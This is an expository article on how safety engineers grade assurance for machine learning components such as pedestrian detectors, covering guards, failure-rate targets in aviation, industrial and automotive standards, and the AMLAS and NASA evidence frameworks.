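# Assurance levels for AI and machine learning components in safety-critical systems

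## Faults, guards and assurance cases

In safety engineering, assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, or that it fails no more often than a stated rate. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, defines it similarly as sufficient grounds for believing that a system will do what its owners intend, within a defined scope and throughout its life, without unacceptable risks. An assurance level is a grade of that confidence. Regulators and engineers have used such grades for decades on aircraft, railways, industrial plant and cars to decide how much checking a part needs and how much of the system's safety may depend on it.

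The grades are hard to apply to a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions written by engineers, such as the neural network that detects pedestrians in a self-driving car's camera images. Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International, both specialists in critical systems, propose a vocabulary for this case in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (July 2024, revised June 2025). They call components and whole architectures assured, weakly assured, unassured or unassurable. These terms depend on older engineering concepts, which need explaining first.

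### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers of critical systems distinguish between failures, errors and faults. A failure is incorrect behavior at the system's boundary. An error is an incorrect state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a programming mistake or a broken wire.

Railway signalling, which Bloomfield and Rushby mention as an early case of safety through active procedures, illustrates the difference between a fault, an error, a failure and a hazard. Signals keep two trains off the same stretch of track. Suppose a programmer writes one wrong condition into the software that sets them. That condition is a fault, and it may do no harm for years. When an unusual sequence of train movements triggers it, the software records an occupied stretch as empty, which is an error. If the signal then turns green for a second train, the signalling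 system has failed. The driver may still see the train ahead in time to avoid a collision, but the failure has created a hazard, which is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm.

There are three ways to deal with this sequence. Fault avoidance aims to leave no wrong condition in the program, through careful design and checking before the line opens. Fault tolerance accepts that some faults will get through, and adds something that stops the error from becoming a failure. For example, engineers could add a second, separately built train detector and set the signal to go red whenever the two detectors disagree. Resilience concerns what people and equipment do once things have gone wrong. The driver brakes, the control room halts other traffic, and the line gets back into service. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) asks safety analysts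 to consider this kind of recovery, both before and after a situation escalates, as well as the loss itself.

Much of the disagreement over learned components is about how much fault avoidance can achieve. If nobody can show that a trained network is free of dangerous faults, the system has to rely more on fault tolerance.

### From hazards to an assurance case

Hazards lie in a system's surroundings, so safety is a property of a system in its setting, not of any part on its own. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but considers software only in its role within a particular aeroplane. A grade for a learned component must likewise refer to a specific use.

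Safety work on a conventional system therefore starts by identifying hazards. Engineers then change the design to remove them or make them less dangerous. If the hazard is fire, they take away sources of ignition and fuel. If that is not enough, they add a suppression system and repeat the analysis, because a failure of that system is a new hazard. They also try to keep the parts that deal with hazards small, simple and separate from everything else, because those parts will need the most assurance.

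Out of this process come the requirements, which state what the system must bring about in the world. An autopilot in its altitude-hold mode must keep the aeroplane's altitude within some range. Specifications state how the system and its parts will behave in order to achieve that, and the implementation is the program and hardware that actually do it. Engineers call it requirements validation when they show that the requirements deal with all the hazards, and this takes a good deal of judgement. Verification comes afterwards and could, in principle, be exact. Bloomfield and Rushby divide it into three questions, which they take from the Overarching Properties, a proposed basis for certifying civil aircraft in the United States:

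- Intent: do the specifications meet the requirements?
- Correctness: does the implementation meet the specifications?
- Innocuity: is everything in the implementation that no requirement asked for harmless?

Engineers answer the first two questions under stated assumptions about the environment and the architecture, and an answer that is correct under those assumptions can fail if one of them is wrong. Innocuity comes up all the time. A program that needs only sines and cosines usually includes an entire mathematical library, and someone has to show that the rest of the library can do no damage.

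An assurance case sets out the reasons for believing all this. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the property at stake is safety. The case consists of claims about the system or its environment, evidence such as measurements, tests and analyses, and an argument that leads from the evidence through smaller claims to a main one.

Suppose an aeroplane has a function that pushes its nose down when a sensor indicates that the wing is meeting the air at too steep an angle. The function's safety case might claim that a fault in a single sensor will never make it push the nose down. The argument splits this claim into three subclaims: the specification lets the function act only when two sensors agree, the software carries out the comparison as specified, and no likely event makes both sensors wrong in the same way at once. A review of the specification supports the first subclaim, and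 code review and tests with false sensor readings support the second. The third needs a study of icing, wiring and maintenance mistakes, and a sceptical assessor would probably start there. If any subclaim fails, the main claim is unsupported. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing safety cases, makes searching for objections to such claims a formal part of the work.

The fatal Boeing 737 crashes involved a function of this kind, known as MCAS. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody had properly addressed the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor. They class this as a failure of requirements validation, and they trace the other system failures in modern aircraft to the same step. They write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. This is notable because the industry uses very little mathematical proof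 to verify software. It relies mostly on code review, static analysis and testing, which are slow and expensive but well understood.

### Where a learned component breaks the chain

Verification is the step that fails when a component is learned. Training adjusts a neural network's numerical weights, often millions or billions of them, until the network gives good answers on a set of examples. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe it as a hope that a network that handles its training examples correctly will also handle everything similar correctly.

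Hazard analysis still works well enough for machine learning components, at least where the system has a definite purpose. A self-driving car must not run into pedestrians, however its software was developed. The difficulty begins with the specification, because nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, what every pedestrian looks like in every light and posture. Engineers turned to training largely for this reason. Without a full specification, there is nothing to compare with the requirements to establish intent, or with the implementation to establish correctness.

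Even if someone managed to write the specification, the weights would still be a problem. An engineer can say what a line of conventional code is for, and a colleague can check whether that is true, but no one can do this for a single weight out of a billion. Innocuity is also harder to establish, because training adjusts the weights together, leaving no obvious way to separate what serves a requirement from what came along with the data. Testing is still possible, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it can probe only a fraction of the possible examples in any feasible time.

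The same paper acknowledges that mathematical proof can establish properties of small networks with few inputs, though not of networks as large and complex as those that interpret a street scene. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) also find that autonomous AI-based systems fall short of the assurance that conventional safety-critical systems reach, but they are somewhat more hopeful about narrowing the gap. They propose extending the conventional methods, partly through causal models of the system and its environment that would allow more rigorous statements about whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent. They expect this to close only part of the gap.

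### Perception, local model, action and guard

A self-driving car uses machine learning in only some of its parts. Perception uses data from cameras, radars and lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light) to build a local model, which represents the current road layout and the positions of other vehicles, pedestrians and obstructions. Action uses the local model to choose and carry out a manoeuvre.

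A simpler machine, such as a thermostat, can skip most of this because it reads the temperature directly from a sensor. The car has no sensor that reads out "cyclist, twelve metres ahead", so it has to work this out from images, which currently requires learned components. The action part may also contain learned components, but engineers have another option there.

Engineers can add a guard, a component that checks another component's behaviour during operation and can override it. A guard on the action part takes the proposed manoeuvre, simulates it against the local model, and blocks it if the result would be unsafe. Engineers can specify such a guard completely, build it by conventional methods and verify it. Its weakness is that it relies on the local model. If perception has missed a cyclist, the guard will meet its specification but still let the car turn across the cyclist's path.

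A backup guard, as Bloomfield and Rushby call it, has its own sensing and forces a safe state, such as a stop, when other layers fail. Automatic emergency braking is close to what they have in mind, with a simple sensor such as a radar, control laws derived from vehicle dynamics, and the brakes. They think strong assurance is feasible for such a device within narrow limits, for example forward collisions on highways at less than 80 miles per hour. They also warn that the device may brake unnecessarily, or brake hard when slowing down a little earlier would have been enough, and that a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision.

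Limits like these are a narrow case of an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to operate. Driving on a motorway or in a traffic jam is easier than driving through a city, so a manufacturer may seek assurance for the easier conditions only and have the system disengage everywhere else. This considerably reduces what has to be assured, but a component now has to recognise when the car has left its domain, which also relies on perception.

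### Two perspectives on the learned part

Safety engineers use the term "assurance credit" for the amount of risk reduction that a safety case may attribute to a component. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two positions on assurance credit for the learned component itself.

The dependability perspective comes from the traditional practice described above. Under it, the people who build and assess a critical system must understand how the system works, what its hazards are, and how the design removes or contains them. Nobody understands a large trained network this well, so the safety case claims no credit for the network and relies on guards around it. Under the trustworthiness perspective, the safety case does claim credit for the learned component, based on how developers trained, tested, analysed or restricted it.

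Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum from pure dependability, which gives the learned component no credit, to pure trustworthiness, which gives it full credit. They doubt that many applications can do without some of both. A guard that has to detect other road users will generally need learned perception, so excluding all learned components leaves few useful guards. They favour a layered arrangement in which an outer guard may itself contain learned components, a simpler guard monitors it, and engineers build and assure the lowest guard conventionally.

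Both names come from people who work from one end of the spectrum, which may colour their account of the other. They acknowledge this and invite others to write the complementary study. In 2024 they granted that both perspectives have merit, but in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) they contrast "safe use of AI" with "safe AI" and argue that attempts to make the AI itself trustworthy are intrinsically difficult and usually yield little credible assurance. They seem to have softened another requirement slightly. The original abstract of their main report required near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, whereas the revised abstract requires thorough understanding of their internal design and operation. It is unclear how an assessor would measure either.

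The four labels belong to the dependability side of this debate. Bloomfield and Rushby attach them to eight box-and-arrow diagrams, which range from learned perception and action components with no guard to a layered system with several backup guards. In the diagrams and accompanying text, a label may apply to a guard, a local model or the whole architecture. A component's inputs therefore matter as much as how well engineers built it. Even a fully verified action guard counts as unassurable if it depends on an unassured local model.

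## What the assurance labels mean and the failure rates behind them

A component is assured if engineers can justifiably claim that its harmful failures are very rare. Bloomfield and Rushby want a number for "very rare", such as no more than once in a million demands, where a demand is an occasion when the component has to do its job. The number matters because engineers treat risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency, so if they cannot make a collision less severe, they have to limit how often it happens.

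The other three labels describe ways of falling short of this. Bloomfield and Rushby do not define them in one place, so the meanings below come from how they use the words in their eight diagrams.

| Label | Meaning | What does not follow | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured | Evidence and argument are strong enough for the claim that rests on the item | That it never fails, or that people will accept the way it intervenes | Components, such as a conventional backup guard; also an architecture that has one |
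| Weakly assured | An argument, usually from diversity, supports a modest claim | That anyone knows how much the diversity helps, or that the item can carry the system's safety alone | A local model built by two different perception systems and the action guard that uses it; also the architecture around them |
| Unassured | Nobody has a justified claim about how often it fails | That it fails often, or that nobody could ever assure it | Components: a local model built by learned perception, and a learned action part |
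| Unassurable | Available methods cannot guarantee the property, or the item depends on something unassured | That its builders did poor work, or that it behaves badly | An action guard that relies on an unassured local model; also an architecture with no better protection |

### Unassured, unassurable and unreliable

"Unassured" describes the evidence that exists today about a component. Suppose a factory buys two identical pressure switches. One arrives with design records, test results and an analysis of how it can fail. The other comes from a bankrupt supplier and has no paperwork. The two switches fail equally often, but the factory can build a safety case only on the first. If somebody later finds the missing records, the second switch can become assured without changing.

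"Unassurable" means that nobody can currently produce the evidence needed for assurance. Further work on a fully verified action guard would not remove the label, because the missing evidence concerns the local model. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the necessary understanding of learned components as "currently infeasible", so a new method could change the verdict. Engineers can also make the system as a whole assurable by adding an assured backup guard, although the original action guard remains unassurable.

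Neither label means "unreliable". Bloomfield and Rushby grant that some unassurable architectures may behave well most of the time, though without a guarantee. An assured component can even be less reliable than an unassured one. Engineers might have excellent evidence that a simple guard fails no more than once in a thousand demands, while a learned detector actually fails once in a million. If nobody can demonstrate the detector's failure rate, a safety case can use only the guard's figure.

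Bloomfield and Rushby use the positive labels a little loosely. They call two architectures with a backup guard "assurable" and a third "assured", with no obvious difference in kind. "Assurable" seems the better word for a diagram, since there is no actual component to collect evidence about. Where they label a box "assured", the reader has to assume that engineers have already collected the evidence for that component.

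### Footnote 19

Read strictly, the labels give a learned component no assurance credit. In footnote 19 of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby offer a milder reading for readers who want to place some confidence in well-examined learned components. They can take "unassured" to mean "somewhat assured" and "assured" to mean "strongly assured", with "weakly assured" in between.

This turns a yes-or-no judgement into a three-step scale. On the strict reading, a safety case for a self-driving car must assume no limit on how often its pedestrian detector could fail, and get all its risk reduction from elsewhere. On the milder reading, the case may attribute a small part of the risk reduction to the detector if its developers chose the training data carefully and tested the result. The footnote gives no figure for that part and no test of when a component counts as well examined. The wording is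 also awkward, because few people would guess that "somewhat assured" ranks below "weakly assured".

The footnote gives no new reading of "unassurable", though that is probably where one matters most. In the diagram with two perception systems, a conventionally built action guard is weakly assured because its local model is weakly assured. By the same logic, a guard on a "somewhat assured" local model should be somewhat assured, so neither the guard nor the architecture around it would still be unassurable. The same design can therefore count as unassurable or merely as poorly assured, depending on whether the assessor initially assumes that learned components have no assurance or a little.

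### Where the failure rates come from

Bloomfield and Rushby also use words such as "weak" and "strong" for the failure rates that an assurance argument can support. Weak assurance might correspond to a rate of 10⁻³, modest assurance to 10⁻⁶, strong assurance to 10⁻⁹ and exceptional assurance to 10⁻¹². They suggest exceptional assurance for artificial general intelligence, if its risks really are existential. On this scale, their own example of an assured system, with one failure in a million demands, has only modest assurance. They call all these allocations speculative because the right values depend on how many systems are in use, how people use them and what harm they can do.

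The scale doesn't specify a unit. The once-in-a-million example is per demand, while the figure behind "strong" comes from aviation and is per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby say their general conclusions hold whichever measure is used. That is fair for their main point, that nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ by testing alone, but the unit matters a lot when comparing the scale with a standard.

The aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flying hour is based on the life of a fleet. Under US guidance, catastrophic failures should be so unlikely that none is expected during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. A modern type makes between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights, averaging about 90 minutes each. The upper figure gives 1.5 × 10⁹ flying hours, so the expected number of failures stays below one only if the rate is below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is rounded to 10⁻⁹.

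The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe, traces the 10⁻⁹ figure to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flying hours. They estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of those accidents, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such causes together. Because adding up every hazard to check this total proved impractical, they assumed that an aeroplane has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which left 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

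The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the whole aeroplane. If an aircraft type had a hundred such conditions, each exactly at its limit, a fleet that flew a billion hours could expect about a hundred catastrophes. The FAA does not expect that many. It states that the values are not accident-rate goals, and it keeps them because aircraft designed with them have proved acceptably safe in service. It also combines them with other rules. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. Anyone who applies the number to a learned component should probably apply these rules too.

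The derivation for cars starts from deaths per mile. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, and there are slightly more than ten fatal accidents per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby first consider a target of one death per billion miles for self-driving cars, about ten times better than human drivers. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a billion miles takes 33 million hours, so the target is 3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. They give it as "around 10⁻⁷", which is about three times too lenient.

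The slip does not affect their conclusion, because they argue that the public would not accept a tenfold improvement. They quote Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, as saying that Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year and that even 320 deaths due to driverless cars would be a disaster. They therefore think it plausible that driverless cars should have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. The target would then be 3 × 10⁻⁹ or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is close to the aviation figure or stricter.

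The case for 10⁻⁹ in cars thus depends on a prediction about public opinion. A regulator satisfied with a tenfold improvement could accept a rate 30 times higher. The two figures also count different things. The one for cars covers every death, whatever the cause, so failures of the car's learned perception could make up only part of it.

A failure rate also needs a definition of failure. Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* explains that the safety analysis of an aircraft function must consider malfunction and unintended function as well as loss of function. The distinction is important for learned perception because a pedestrian detector that stops working can raise an alarm, but one that reports an empty road when someone is crossing gives no warning.

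### The scale against the standards

Bloomfield and Rushby write that weak and modest assurance correspond to the lower levels of established standards. They point to design assurance levels (DALs) C and D in DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, and to safety integrity levels (SILs) 1 to 3 in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry. DALs run from E, the lowest, to A, and SILs run from 1 to 4. The table gives the highest failure rate associated with each level. It also includes the automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) of ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles.

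| Standard | What the figure counts | Lowest level | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C levels, with FAA limits | Average probability of a failure condition, per flight hour | D: 10⁻³ | C: 10⁻⁵ | B: 10⁻⁷ | A: 10⁻⁹ |
| IEC 61508, low demand | Probability of dangerous failure, per demand | SIL 1: 10⁻¹ | SIL 2: 10⁻² | SIL 3: 10⁻³ | SIL 4: 10⁻⁴ |
| IEC 61508, high demand | Dangerous failures, per hour | SIL 1: 10⁻⁵ | SIL 2: 10⁻⁶ | SIL 3: 10⁻⁷ | SIL 4: 10⁻⁸ |
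| ISO 26262 | Random hardware failures, per hour | ASIL A: none | ASIL B: 10⁻⁷ | ASIL C: 10⁻⁷ | ASIL D: 10⁻⁸ |

(DAL E is missing because it covers software whose failure has no effect on safety, for which the FAA sets no limit.)

The assurance labels are comparable to aviation's DALs. DAL D applies to software whose failure would have minor effects, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, and weak assurance matches its limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. DAL C applies where the effects would be major, which can include injuries to passengers. Modest assurance, at 10⁻⁶, falls between the DAL C and DAL B limits. But manufacturers never have to demonstrate that they meet the limit for minor failures. The FAA considers that current airliners meet it because their makers follow normal industry practice.

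The comparison with IEC 61508 is less straightforward because that standard has two sets of figures. *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a note from the automation equipment maker Omron, explains that one set gives the probability of failure on demand and the other gives dangerous failures per hour. The first set is for functions that have to act no more than once a year, as the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs explains.

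Each SIL covers a tenfold range below its limit, and no single unit places both weak and modest assurance within SILs 1 to 3. Per demand, weak assurance lies on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, but modest assurance is stricter than any SIL, because the SIL 4 range ends at 10⁻⁵. Per hour, modest assurance lies on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, but weak assurance is a hundred times worse than the SIL 1 limit. The chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* confirms that the standard's lowest level for critical hardware is 100,000 hours without a failure, which is 10⁻⁵ per hour.

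Systems with the same failure rate per demand can have very different failure rates per hour. An emergency shutdown system that fails on one demand in a thousand (10⁻³ per demand) and has to act once a year will fail about once in a thousand years, or roughly 10⁻⁷ times per hour. A car's pedestrian detector might have the same failure rate per demand but encounter a hundred pedestrians an hour. It will miss one about every ten hours, which is nearly a million times as often as the shutdown system fails.

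Learned perception works continuously, so a failure rate per hour usually describes it better than a rate per demand. A rate per demand suits a backup guard that seldom has to act, but an emergency brake in city traffic may well act more than once a year and so need the hourly figures. If "weak assurance" means 10⁻³ failures per hour, it is weaker than the lowest level in IEC 61508.

### What an integrity level requires

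An integrity level sets how carefully engineers must work, and nobody measures a component's failure rate to assign it. The FAA's guidance bases the rigour of development on how severe the effects of a malfunction could be. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* quotes the purpose of DO-178C, which is to provide guidance for the production of airborne software. A team working to DAL A must meet more objectives than a team working to DAL D, and must have more of its work checked independently.

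Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, from a company that sells tools for verifying software, prints a column of failure rates beside the levels. These rates apply to failure conditions of the aircraft, so DAL A does not mean that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. Engineers can calculate the rates for hardware because they know how often valves and relays wear out. Software fails because of mistakes in its design rather than wear, and Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* acknowledges that such failures do not allow the same kind of calculation. ISO 26262 does not set a failure rate for software either. Its figures are for random hardware failures only, and engineers choose the ASIL by judging how severe an accident would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could keep control.

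A target failure rate is one of three conditions for a SIL. According to the equipment maker ABB, a safety function must also satisfy rules on its architecture, such as how many hardware faults it can tolerate, and on the methods engineers used to design and build it.

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, describe ADIMA, a learned component whose assurance level depends on its use. ADIMA identifies devices connected to an aircraft computer by comparing their voltages at different currents with laboratory measurements. It needs DAL D if it controls cabin lighting, but DAL A if it controls emergency lighting. The network makes the same mistakes in both uses, but they can do more damage in emergency lighting, so its engineers have to do more work. Luettig and colleagues conclude that parts of the emergency lighting system need redundant and dissimilar versions, so that a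 common error cannot disable all of it.

Three other kinds of grade have similar names but measure different things. Levels of autonomy, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses to introduce its guidance in stages, describe how much of a task people hand over to a machine. Legal risk classes, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, determine which legal duties apply to a system's suppliers and users. Audit assurance levels describe how thoroughly outside auditors have checked an AI company's claims about its systems and practices.

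### Rate and confidence

A failure rate is of little use without a stated level of confidence in it. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) describe a dependability case as reasoning that supports a claim at a particular level of confidence. If two assessors both say that an emergency brake fails no more than once in 100,000 demands, but one has 60 per cent confidence and the other has 99 per cent, a regulator should treat their statements very differently.

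Even 99 per cent leaves more doubt than it seems to. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, start from the observation that people can rarely assert a claim about safety or reliability with certainty. Suppose an assessor has doubt x that the brake's probability of failure on demand is at most y. In the worst case, if the claim is wrong, the brake fails every time. The chance that it fails on the next demand is then

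(1 − x) × y + x.

With x = 0.01 and y = 10⁻⁵, the worst case is just over one in a hundred. Almost all of it comes from the assessor's doubt, so a better brake would hardly change it. To bring the worst case down to 10⁻³, the assessor would have to be at least 99.9 per cent confident, however low the claimed rate was.

This is usually too pessimistic, since most assessors will have some evidence that the brake works reasonably well. If they could rule out a failure rate above one in a hundred demands, the final x in the formula would become x × 0.01, and the chance of failure would fall to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Evidence for a modest claim that is almost certainly true can therefore be more useful than further evidence for an ambitious one.

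*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a way to calculate confidence in a safety case from the way its claims break down into smaller ones. It distinguishes between the confidence a decision requires and the confidence the argument provides. Some caution about the resulting percentages is reasonable, because earlier methods of this kind have given implausible results in some cases.

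The same distinction shows that the labels are ambiguous. In footnote 19, adjectives such as "strongly" indicate confidence in the properties claimed for a component, but on the scale from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹², similar adjectives indicate the failure rate that an argument can support. "Weakly assured" could therefore describe a guard with excellent evidence for one failure in a thousand demands or thin evidence for one in a million. An assessor who uses the label in a safety case has to state the rate, its unit and the confidence separately.

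## Trustworthy components and the evidence from how they were developed

Some learned components do jobs that no conventional component can check. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) describes a model that examines retinal scans and decides how urgently a patient needs a referral. On one set of test cases, the model classed urgent patients as routine 13 times, while one of the eight human specialists who judged the same cases did so 20 times. With no conventional check available, a hospital that gives the model no assurance credit has to rely entirely on clinicians, some of whom may miss more of the urgent patients than the model does.

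Cases like this are the best reason to give a learned component some credit of its own. Developers can measure its mistakes on data not used in training, compare them with the mistakes of the people who do the job now, and show an assessor how they chose the data and trained the model. Under a strict reading of the labels, a detector built with great care and one that a student trained in an afternoon are both unassured, which seems to discard useful information.

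### AMLAS and a pedestrian detector

AMLAS is the University of York's method for collecting evidence from a machine learning component's development. Engineers follow it as they develop the component, and each of its six stages ends with an argument for the component's safety case. It mainly covers networks trained on labelled data before they enter service. Many of its examples concern pedestrian detection, so readers can follow one detector through all the stages.

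In the scoping stage, engineers start from the hazards of the whole car and work out how the detector could contribute to them. They might require that, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector identifies pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. This requirement and the descriptions of the car and its environment define the main claim of the detector's safety case, that the detector meets its allocated safety requirements. The argument assumes that these requirements are the right ones, and the safety case for the whole car has to justify that assumption.

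The second stage turns the requirement into something developers can measure. For example, the detector must locate a person to within 5 pixels and recognise whether anyone is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93, in all expected lighting conditions and whatever the person's pose. Experts review these figures, or engineers simulate a car whose detector exactly meets them and check whether it drives safely. The results support the claim that the figures capture what the original requirement meant. This step is important because, as Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge, developers generally cannot measure risk or safety directly from a model.

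The next stage is data management, which requires images that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For this detector, that means camera positions like those on the car, images from all times of day, consistent labels for partly hidden pedestrians, and enough examples of the rarer conditions. Developers log how they collected and altered the images, and they check the result for gaps. Some gaps are inevitable because there are so many possible combinations of conditions. In a similar example about road signs, 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations. The log and the checks support the claim that the data are good enough to make a safe model possible, but they cannot guarantee that the model will be safe.

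During model learning, developers train several candidate networks and compare them on test images kept out of training. If the candidates do badly in bright sunlight, the developers collect more sunny images. The test results and a record of the developers' decisions support the claim that they chose a suitable model and trained it properly.

A separate team then verifies the detector by looking for realistic ways to make it fail, such as a combination of fog, rain and ice. The team hides its test images from the developers so that they cannot tune the network to pass. It may also blur images to find out how much dirt on the lens the detector can tolerate, or use mathematical proof where feasible. This evidence supports the claim that the detector meets each requirement on inputs that were not used in its development.

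The last stage, deployment, concerns whether the car can cope with the mistakes developers expect the detector to make. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the detector is right in only 80 per cent of video frames, and the car uses the majority result from several consecutive frames. With five frames and independent mistakes, the majority would be right about 94 per cent of the time. But consecutive frames show the same person in the same coat against the same background, so mistakes will tend to repeat and the real gain will be smaller. The car also monitors whether its surroundings still match the developers' assumptions, and hands control to the driver if it gets too dark. A log of expected mistakes and tests of the complete car support the claim that the detector still meets its requirements in use.

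Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, believe they were the first to apply the whole method independently of its authors. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. Its operational design domain is minimal, but the safety case still contained 34 items of evidence. They found that simulated images were a particular problem for negative examples (images without a pedestrian), probably because real streets contain far more things that a network could mistake for a person. They also learned that the whole team has to agree on the score for choosing between candidate networks, because it involves important trade-offs. They consider their evidence sufficient for SMIRK, but it comes from a simulated car.

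AMLAS has spread beyond cars. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) also discusses its use in health care and aerospace.

### NASA's list

Aviation has a similar list of evidence. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, wrote it at NASA's Ames Research Center to help the FAA and the industry develop rules. They focus on neural networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. At a minimum, they want evidence about:

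- the requirements, including the intended function, the safety constraints and the operating environment
- the model's performance, complexity and design, and the choice of learning algorithm
- whether the model achieves the required performance during development, after development, and after conversion into the program that runs on the aircraft
- the details of the implementation that matter for this conversion
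- the integration of the program into its component and then into the larger system
- the verification and validation of all of the above, including how well the data cover the requirements

AMLAS also covers much of this, but has less on converting the network for on-board use. Engineers may have to simplify a network to fit a small on-board processor, and the simplified version can make different mistakes from the one they tested.

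Agogino and colleagues do not consider how much of this evidence is sufficient for a component of a given criticality, or how to determine that criticality. They intend to address sufficiency in a future revision. An engineer could therefore collect all the listed evidence for ADIMA, the component that identifies devices on an aircraft, and still not know whether ADIMA is good enough for emergency lighting or only for cabin lighting.

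### Assurance measures

Engineers can calculate a probability to express how much assurance the evidence gives. Ganesh Pai, who also worked on NASA's list, developed this idea with Erfan Asaadi and Ewen Denney. They start from an assurance property, something engineers want to be true of a component or system, such as a sensor's accuracy. An assurance measure is a probability, or a probability distribution, that expresses how confident engineers can be in that property.

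In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023, first presented in 2019), Asaadi, Denney and Pai apply this to an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. A camera on the wing films the runway, and a network with more than two million parameters estimates how far the nose wheel is from the centreline. The researchers trained a second, statistical model to predict the network's error on each image and the uncertainty of that prediction. All the images came from a flight simulator.

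Asaadi and colleagues then tested the second model on new images from the conditions it was trained on. About 68 per cent of the network's errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, and 91 per cent fell within two, compared with about 95 per cent for normally distributed errors. They consider this reasonably accurate, but nearly twice as many errors as expected lay outside two standard deviations, and unexpectedly large errors matter most for safety. The uncertainty rose noticeably in fog and at six in the evening, and they concluded that neither the network nor the statistical model should be trusted in those conditions. They also had no accuracy requirement for the network, so their measure could not show whether the network was accurate enough.

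Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, turn to the whole aircraft. The property is now that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline, and the assurance measure is

Pr(|CTE| < 2 m),

where CTE, the cross-track error, is the aircraft's true distance from the centreline. They calculate it with a probabilistic model that combines the camera image, the network's estimates, a check for unusual images and the aircraft's previous position. The model also forecasts the next two seconds. In one test scenario it was about 95 per cent confident that the aircraft was within the limit. If it gives a probability of 30 per cent or more that the aircraft is outside the limit, the claim no longer holds, and the aircraft can slow down or stop. Asaadi and colleagues chose 30 per cent with their industrial partners as a compromise between the risk of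 leaving the runway and the nuisance of stopping too often.

The table compares this model with the network's own estimates. "Safe" is the percentage of positions inside the limit that each identified as inside, and "unsafe" is the percentage of positions outside the limit that each identified as outside.

| Network's training images | Test conditions | Network: safe | Network: unsafe | Model: safe | Model: unsafe |
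|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 07:30 | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 | 83% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 07:30 | 87% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear weather | Overcast, 12:15 | 100% | 1% | 80% | 99% |
| Clear weather | Clear, 11:45 | 100% | 20% | 98% | 80% |

The network trained in clear weather missed 99 per cent of the unsafe positions under an overcast sky. The model caught nearly all of them but raised a false alarm for one safe position in five. This is a good argument for monitoring a learned component in operation, but the model includes 280 decision trees also trained on runway images, so engineers would have to assure a second learned component. Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is not exhaustive and leave the reliability of the model's software for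 later work.

The 95 per cent is the model's confidence in its estimate of the aircraft's position at one moment, not a success rate for taxiing. An aircraft 2.5 metres from the centreline may still be safely on the runway. A safety case would need the number of times per hour that aircraft leave the runway.

### Burton on assurance under uncertainty

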